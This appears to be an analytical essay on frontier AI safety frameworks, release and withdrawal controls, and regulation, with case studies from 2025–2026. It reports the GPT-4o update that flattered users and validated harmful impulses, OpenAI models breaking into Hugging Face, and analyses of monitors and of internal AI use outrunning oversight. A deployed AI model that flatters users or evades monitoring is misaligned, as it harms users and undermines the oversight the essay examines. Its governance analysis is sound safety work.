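OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, regardless of its plans for release. The Critical level thus extends the threshold rule from deployment to a second control action, continuing to train the model. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first policy. DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

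OpenAI applied its higher level in August 2026, when it said that after internal tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI describes this level as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety testing, pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, and slow development until the right safeguards were in place. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to be placed at this level.

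"Cannot rule out" works as a verbal margin. OpenAI began to act while still uncertain, as if *m* + *b* had reached the threshold *T*, although *m* alone might not have. This is good evidence that a threshold can lead a company to do something burdensome.

The threshold's contribution to the slowdown is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new measures both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. The measures included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise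 the framework.

### What developers promise besides thresholds

A checklist of unsafe control actions would add a great deal to a framework with only the threshold rule, but existing frameworks, and the policies companies have published around them, already address some of the same problems.

For example, since August OpenAI has required monitoring of every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is close to one of Thomas's templates for a controller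 constraint, "shall provide the command within F seconds of G", with the time limit set to 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

Anthropic relies more on periodic review. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report describes the safeguards and their effectiveness, estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must track and report any noteworthy later departures from the practices it described. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed publicly.

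Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Some reviews have happened without either trigger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines part of the August report. It was written for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the text, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

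Both companies are also moving from fixed lists of safeguards towards arguments about risk. Anthropic found that specifying the controls for future models in advance was "overly rigid", and now describes the case a developer should make instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. In the threshold rule, *S* would then depend on whether somebody finds the argument convincing. An argument can include evidence that a list would miss, but Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

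Anthropic's policy gives much less attention to withdrawal. Version 3.4 has conditions for delaying a release and rules for reporting on released models, but no condition under which the company must take a model offline, though its references to pausing "deployment" might cover this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to external release, and also covers incident response. An STPA analyst would find some controller constraints already in these documents, and would probably have most to add about the period after release.

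### Judging the AI research threshold

Automated research has been the hardest threshold for Anthropic to define, and the company's judgements about it in 2026 show how uncertain *m* can be.

Under Anthropic's policy at the start of the year, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. But the company wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose not to rely on those assessments alone and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

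METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the model in Anthropic's February report scored so highly on the tests that the results no longer showed how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Biology tests had a similar problem. Anthropic wrote of a "zone of ambiguity" in which models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

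Version 3.4 defines the automated research threshold differently. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

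A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year. Together they give

3 × 3 = 9

A year at double the rate would therefore produce a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, not an 18-fold one. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress may not increase in proportion to research inputs.

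In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, which said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, which had access to that version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

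Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot easily check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could accelerate other developers.

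Anthropic settled the matter on 10 November in an amendment to the prospectus (form S-1) it had filed before selling shares to the public. The company had determined that it met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In early November, it added that this had happened before. The final amendment dropped a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

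Zinner defends the use of expectations. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will make its safety decisions late. But relying on expectations replaces a measurement with a forecast, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

The determination leaves it unclear whether the rules on external review and conditional delay now apply. Those rules cover a "highly capable" *model*, meaning one that has crossed this same threshold, and they may not apply if the company has met the threshold but no existing model has. One day before the determination, Anthropic published an assessment in which it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, the assessment and the determination can both be true, because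 the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to change thresholds that get in their way, but argues that they should honour them. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July, as its models approached it. The July revision excluded a case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

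Anthropic's determination in November is evidence against the suspicion that it was raising the threshold to avoid meeting it. But meeting the threshold only called for the measures in the company's own plan and did not oblige it to stop anything. The company had already made progress on one of those measures. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, about three months before its target date.

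### Harms outside the thresholds

Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. None of the four thresholds would apply if a new model helped criminals defraud thousands of people or gave many users dangerous medical advice, but an STPA could list those outcomes as losses.

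Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks either. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough to qualify, but finds it odd to leave it out of the core threats and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. A model with Astra's hacking ability would meet a Critical threshold at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, although Anthropic could still restrict it under other policies.

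### The case for thresholds

Covering so few harms lets a company with four thresholds direct its best people and most of its testing to the outcomes that would be hardest to recover from. A UCA catalogue doesn't set such priorities by itself, because it may have hundreds of entries and includes no estimate of how likely each one is.

Thresholds can also lead developers to build safeguards. Anthropic credits its early policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching models. To comply with its ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, but the protections exist, and other developers have built similar classifiers.

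Writing a threshold down in advance makes it harder to move unnoticed. METR could question Anthropic's description of the acceleration because the company had published a factor of 2 to compare it with. The 2026 revisions weaken this advantage, since a company can change its own policy, but each revision appears in a public changelog.

Finally, a threshold lets a company decide how much ability is too much, before it has a finished model and customers waiting for it. When OpenAI's staff tested Astra, they had to judge whether it had reached the Critical level, but they did not have to agree under pressure on where that level should be.

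## Who can release, restrict or withdraw a model

Wherever a threshold is set, someone still has to hold a model back or take it offline. An STPA of release decisions first has to list the commands these people can give and the hazards those commands could cause. It then has to name the people and the information they have when they decide.

### Six release actions and five hazards

Imagine a developer that trains frontier models, uses them inside the company and sells access to outsiders. Once a model exists, the developer can take six release actions:

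| Code | Release action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Approve internal use | Staff, or AI agents working for them, start to use the model inside the company |
| R2 | Open outside access | Outsiders get the model at a stated access level, from a small trusted group up to downloadable weights |
| R3 | Apply safeguards | Filters, monitoring and access rules start to work and keep working |
| R4 | Restrict access | The developer narrows who may use the model, or for what |
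| R5 | Withdraw or roll back | The developer takes the model offline or returns its users to an earlier version |
| R6 | Report | The developer tells authorities or the public about a risk or an incident |

R4 and R5 apply inside the company as well as outside. The developer can reverse them with R1 or R2, so a restriction that lasts too long will appear in the UCA catalogue as an R1 or R2 that comes too late. R3 has no opposite on the list and stays in effect as long as the safeguards run. The analyst therefore has to test its duration directly, for example by asking what happens if a filter stops working while people can still reach the model. R6 is a single event that nobody can take back, and its risks are that the developer doesn't report, reports at the wrong time, or reports incompletely.

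Each of the five hazards can lead to several losses:

| Code | Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | People who intend harm can use a model whose safeguards cannot stop them | Deaths and injuries; damage to property and infrastructure |
| H2 | A model behaves harmfully in ordinary use and nobody detects it | Deaths and injuries; financial or psychological harm to users |
| H3 | Internal use of a model outruns the company's oversight of it | Damage to the company's systems or other people's; loss of human control over AI systems |
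| H4 | Nobody can restrict a dangerous model in time | Any of the losses above, on a larger scale |
| H5 | People lose a model they depend on | Interrupted medical, security or business services, and the harm that follows |

H1 and H4 can occur separately. A developer that finds a weakness in its filter and can close access within minutes has H1 but not H4. If the developer has published the weights, it has H4 as soon as the model proves dangerous, even if nobody has misused the model yet. Without H5, an analyst would have little reason to mark any withdrawal as unsafe, and the catalogue would favour restriction in almost every context.

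Laws and company policies tend to count only very large losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, uses similar numbers but counts serious injuries along with deaths. An incident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would reach the bill's casualty figure but not OpenAI's. The table above includes smaller losses because H2 and H5 will often cause harm spread thinly over many people.

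### Who decides inside a company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy, make the main decision. They judge whether a Risk Report is adequate and settle any deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model and checks major contracts against the policy.

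After the two decision-makers approve a report, Anthropic tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided. The board and the trust must approve the report only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that the company's models add relatively little risk because other developers' systems pose risks anyway. In all other cases, the board gives feedback after the decision, so it can only help correct mistakes that have already been made.

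Outside reviewers usually get involved late too. When the policy requires an external review, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board sees the report, and may later require this. Reports follow a calendar rather than release dates, although Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it opens a significantly more capable model to the public.

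The policy lets staff raise concerns without going through the officer. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and anyone on staff can anonymously report a possible breach to the officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. This second channel matters because a controller whose process model is wrong will have difficulty noticing the error.

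OpenAI divides the decision among more bodies. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews two reports on a model, one of them about the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A board committee oversees major releases. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Anthropic's policy gives its board a comparable say only when the marginal risk argument is important.

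OpenAI's directors also have less freedom than most in how they decide. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation. Under the concession that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers most important, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The concession does not give the board any new release action.

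These documents are less specific about models already in use. Under its incident plan, OpenAI gathers warnings from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain incidents". The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not say whether such action includes taking a model offline, or who would have to agree. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs deployment.

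OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Those conditions are a very useful starting point for an analyst looking for contexts in which R4 or R5 is necessary. But if something seriously undermines the justification for a model covered by EU law, the framework's response is to reassess the risk and update the model's report. It does not mention restricting or withdrawing the model at that point.

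Company structures also change faster than the documents that describe them. The May framework lists OpenAI's Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. By mid-August the company had dissolved its Preparedness team and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD incident database entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A control structure drawn in May would have needed checking again three months later.

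For the imagined developer, a control structure that combines features of both companies would look like this:

| Controller | Release actions it can take or stop | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and other leaders | Decide on R1, R2 and R5 | Risk reports, the safety officer's advice |
| Safety officer or advisory group | Approves R1 and R2, or advises on them | Tests of ability, evidence about safeguards, complaints from staff |
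| Board and its safety committee | Can delay R2 | The leaders' decisions and reports, sometimes only afterwards |
| Product teams | Build and run R3; carry out R2, R4 and R5 | Instructions from leaders, performance of the product, customers' requests |
| Monitoring and incident teams | Start R4 in an emergency; prepare R6 | Automated alerts, reports from staff, users and the press |
| Outside evaluators | None | Access to models and private reports, on terms agreed with the company |
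| Governments | Can block R2 or order R4 and R5 where the law allows | Tests before release, reports under R6 |

Some of these entries are assumptions. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework do not specify who may withdraw a model, so assigning R5 to the leaders and emergency restrictions to the incident team is a guess at a sensible arrangement. Outside evaluators have no commands and can affect a release only by changing what a controller believes or what the public does.

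### The missing names in the public record

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew a much more detailed map of a single situation, a company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They focused on cases where people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. In the worked example's terms, they examined what happens after R1 and how it could lead to H3.

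The company in the paper is generic. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed it from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from technical documentation and risk reports, and from laws in California and the European Union. Where the documents were not enough, they made simplifying assumptions. They then applied STPA and two other methods:

- STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks a written description of how an organisation is meant to work for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.
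- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) asks whether ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard even if every control works as designed.

No developer publishes the kind of description that STECA needs, so the analysis used one compiled from public sources. This was turned into a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and the feedback. Of the 15 controllers, six are people or teams, five are AI systems (such as a model that reviews code) and four are parts of the infrastructure (such as the program that decides which commands an agent may run). Checking the table revealed about 50 points at which the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent.

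These points were unevenly spread. The sources describe monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail, and most of the questions there concern whether a control is fast or strong enough. One is whether a human review that comes about 30 minutes after an agent finishes is soon enough, given how quickly agents act. The sources contain much less about who sets policy. For four control actions, Carlucci and colleagues found no named controller:

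- keeping the rules on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Pausing and restricting correspond to R4 and R5, and reporting incidents is R6, so half of the six release actions have no publicly named owner in this model, at least for internal use. Californian law already requires developers to assess these risks and report incidents, which makes company privacy a less convincing explanation for the missing names in those two cases.

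The table also lists feedback as absent in five of its 21 rows, all of which concern policy or high-level decisions. In two of these rows the controller is known to be an executive-level safety officer, who makes scaling decisions and can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The sources do not specify what information the officer receives about either. An analyst who identified the missing controllers would still have to find out what feedback they receive.

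Carlucci and colleagues emphasise that the public sources identify someone who can expand a model's deployment, through the temporary authorisation, but nobody with a matching power to contract it. Their own table weakens this contrast, because the officer's scaling decisions include the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The narrower finding is still important. A company may have someone who can set limits when it plans a deployment but nobody whose stated job is to pull back a model that is already running.

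None of this proves that developers lack such people. Carlucci and colleagues write that internal owners "may exist but be undisclosed", and they treat each gap as a reason to ask for disclosure. A company could well have an on-call engineer with the authority to switch off any model and never mention it publicly. OpenAI's August rule on pausing training runs and evaluations after an alert fills part of the gap, but it doesn't cover released models. Outsiders have only the public record, whereas a developer making its own checklist can fill in names from its staff directory. If its staff can't agree on whose name goes next to R5, the developer has found a lack of clear ownership that outsiders could only suspect.

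Their STPA covers less ground than the 21-row table. It has three controllers: the company's safety and security staff, a software engineer and the AI agent itself. Their seven control actions include stopping a running copy of the model, changing its permissions and writing code. Testing these against the four types produced 22 UCAs. In one, the safety staff stop a copy of the model too late, after it has produced harmful output. None of the UCAs concerns the release of a model to the public, so they cannot be used as a release checklist without further work.

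The column for actions stopped too soon or applied too long is empty for all seven actions. This makes sense for a single command such as stopping a copy of the model, but the list has no command for starting one again, so an analyst using it would find no entry for an agent that stays off after people need it back. With the same omission in a list of release actions, the analyst would miss much of H5.

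In the last step, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, roughly eleven for each unsafe control action, which were then independently verified. They found the scenarios far too specific for such a simple control structure, so a second copy of the model grouped them into general types. The text puts the number of types at about 30, but the table lists 35. Carlucci and colleagues caution that using language models this way can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

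Many of the general types would apply to a release committee with little change. In one, the controller knows that it should act, but the organisation's procedures take so long that the action no longer helps. In another, each controller assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem. In a third, the safe action has bad consequences for the person taking it or for their organisation, as recommending that a product be postponed can.

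The FRAM analysis found four ways in which a well-designed structure could decay. Policies that shape every control at once can drift in the same direction, as exceptions accumulate and staff drop alerts that never seem to find anything. The agent's code can gradually become the standard by which people and programs judge its later code. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of examining the code. The fourth, which bears most directly on R1, is that when a company switches to a new model, the agent's abilities change overnight but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. A release committee could then approve the new model because the safeguards had worked well with the old one.

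FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work is supposed to happen. They expect other analysts would draw a different structure from the same documents, and they declined to rank their findings without data on how often things go wrong. To supply the missing data, they suggest that developers publish aggregate figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

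### Governments as controllers

A government can gain feedback about a model, control over it, or both. A June 2026 executive order mainly provides feedback. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The government can get access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare article on the questions it leaves open argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

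The government also has commands that lawmakers designed for other purposes. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Export law is meant to control what leaves the country. The government can use it to cut off access to a model, but lawmakers did not write it for deciding whether the model's filters are good enough or what the developer must do to restore access.

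Bills in Congress would create more direct powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. None of the four was law in early December 2026.

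| Measure | Command over a release | Feedback to the government |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | None | Voluntary access to models before R2 |
| MONITOR Act | R2 needs the government's approval | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Can block R2 and order an emergency halt | Government evaluators inside companies, testing models before R1 and R2 |
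| AI Kill Switch Act | Can order emergency action | Consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |

The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up models that may be harmless. If the regulator instead had only the power to block releases, its failure to act would let a dangerous model through. An STPA of either law would list the regulator's failure to act as an unsafe control action, but the resulting harms would differ.

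Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. It is the only one that would have the government itself test models, and the only one that would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. R1 to R6 don't include that last command because they begin once a model exists. They think the bill's biggest problem is timing, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. For much of that period, the secretary could have the power to stop a model without much of the testing meant to show when to use that power.

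The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies more on transparency rules, independent audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, called it "a visibility bill at heart" but also noted its emergency authority. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published framework and an annual independent audit.

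A federal law can also remove controllers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws. States such as California currently receive some of the reports under R6, so such a law could add a federal command while cutting off feedback to the states. The three main December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

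The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different weakness, that a developer may be unable to carry out an order to withdraw a model. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that the Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. For a model that runs on the company's own computers, this mostly requires engineering and deciding who may give the order, but the company would still have no control over weights it had already published.

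## Releasing a model, or holding it back, in the wrong conditions

A developer that can withdraw a model still has to recognise when it should. The same is true of every other release action, and the first two types of unsafe control action help an analyst find the conditions that matter.

The table below shows example entries from applying the two types to R1 to R5 at the imagined developer. Each row has the five parts of a full UCA, and the codes P and N stand for "provided" and "not provided".

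| Entry | Controller | Type | Release action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Leaders | provide | approval for internal use (R1) | when the monitoring still suits an older, weaker model | H3 |
| P2 | Leaders | provide | outside access (R2) | when the model encourages users' delusions or harmful impulses | H2 |
| P3 | Leaders | provide | outside access for everyone (R2) | when the model can help a novice make a biological weapon and users can get past its filter | H1 |
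| P4 | Product teams | provide | a safeguard (R3) | when it blocks medical or security work for which people have no adequate substitute | H5 |
| P5 | Incident team | provides | a restriction (R4) | when it cuts off defenders who are repairing flaws that attackers already know | H5 |
| P6 | Government | provides | an order to withdraw (R5) | when people depend on the model and other available models have the same dangerous ability | H5 |
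| N1 | Leaders | do not provide | outside access for vetted defenders (R2) | when attackers have a comparable model and the defenders have no adequate substitute | H5 |
| N2 | Product teams | do not provide | safeguards (R3) | when a model kept from the public is working on the company's own systems | H3 |
| N3 | Incident team | does not provide | a restriction (R4) | when users are sharing a working method of getting past a filter | H1 |
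| N4 | Leaders | do not provide | a rollback (R5) | when a released model is harming people in ordinary use | H2 |

A real catalogue would have many more rows, such as a version of P3 for each kind of weapon. No row here covers withholding internal use, because a model that nobody runs leads to none of the five hazards. A company that relied on its newest model to find flaws in its own security might need such a row.

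### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April.

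OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback from users, when ChatGPT had 500 million of them a week. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The braking system at Warsaw also combined reasonable parts that behaved badly together.

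Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a model on small groups of users, and people seemed to like the new version. Expert testers talked to the model too, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured it.

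The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because signals from users were positive, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". It promised to treat personality, deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

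No capability threshold was relevant to the decision. OpenAI checks potentially frontier models for the ability to cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and flattery doesn't increase either ability. Its other safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and in this case the users had done nothing wrong.

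### Whether the entry is obvious only in hindsight

A catalogue written before the update could have contained P2, because OpenAI already had most of the knowledge needed to write it. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. An analyst who started from H2, harmful behaviour in ordinary use, would have had to ask which behaviours count as harmful, and could have found sycophancy in the company's documents.

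The analyst might not have started from H2. OpenAI wrote that even a year earlier it had not seen so many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus. An analyst at the company might therefore have listed only hazards involving misuse. The four types would then have produced no entry about flattery, however carefully the analyst applied them. Anyone listing hazards today has the advantage of knowing what happened to GPT-4o.

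The catalogue would probably have been most useful for finding the missing test. Thomas's rule requires a controller's process model to include every variable in its hazardous contexts. Without predicting how the reward signals would interact, an analyst could have compared the behaviours that the Model Spec discourages with those that OpenAI measured before a launch, and found that sycophancy was discouraged but not measured.

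Even with P2 in front of them, OpenAI's leaders might have launched. The corresponding constraint forbids opening access when the model encourages delusions or harmful impulses, and they did not know that it did. They knew only that some experienced testers were uneasy. A usable constraint would have to cover that situation, perhaps by forbidding a launch until someone has found out what is bothering the testers. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence comes close to this. Such a rule would also delay some harmless updates, because testers will sometimes feel that something is off about those too, and GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year.

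### Access that is too wide, too narrow or for the wrong people

P3 covers opening a model to everyone, but the same model might be safe if fewer people had access to it. Outside access can be set at different levels, as Autobrake's command can, so an analyst has to look for contexts in which each level is wrong.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, with different access conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Organisations have to apply for Mythos.

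| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The general public and developers | Vetted organisations in cyberdefence and the life sciences |
| Risky requests | Filters send many of them to a weaker model | Verified users can get help that Fable's filters block |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |

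Fable's users lose little outside the sensitive fields. On one test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Users working in the sensitive fields can be denied Fable's help altogether. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

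In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. These judgements about capability thresholds determine how strong the protections must be, but someone still has to decide which laboratories and security teams may use the model with fewer of them.

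**Too wide.** In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make an earlier model, Mythos Preview, generally available because its abilities had increased so much. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had previously considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The model's abilities were no less dangerous, but Anthropic had built safeguards that it thought would hold, which changed the second half of P3's context, "users can get past its filter". If Anthropic was wrong about the filter, the wide release was unsafe.

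**Too narrow.** Fable 5 also reached the public with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate, because useful and harmful biology can look much the same. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic therefore set its filter to block some requests that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin much like the one in the threshold rule. In August, it retrained the filter and cut the biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

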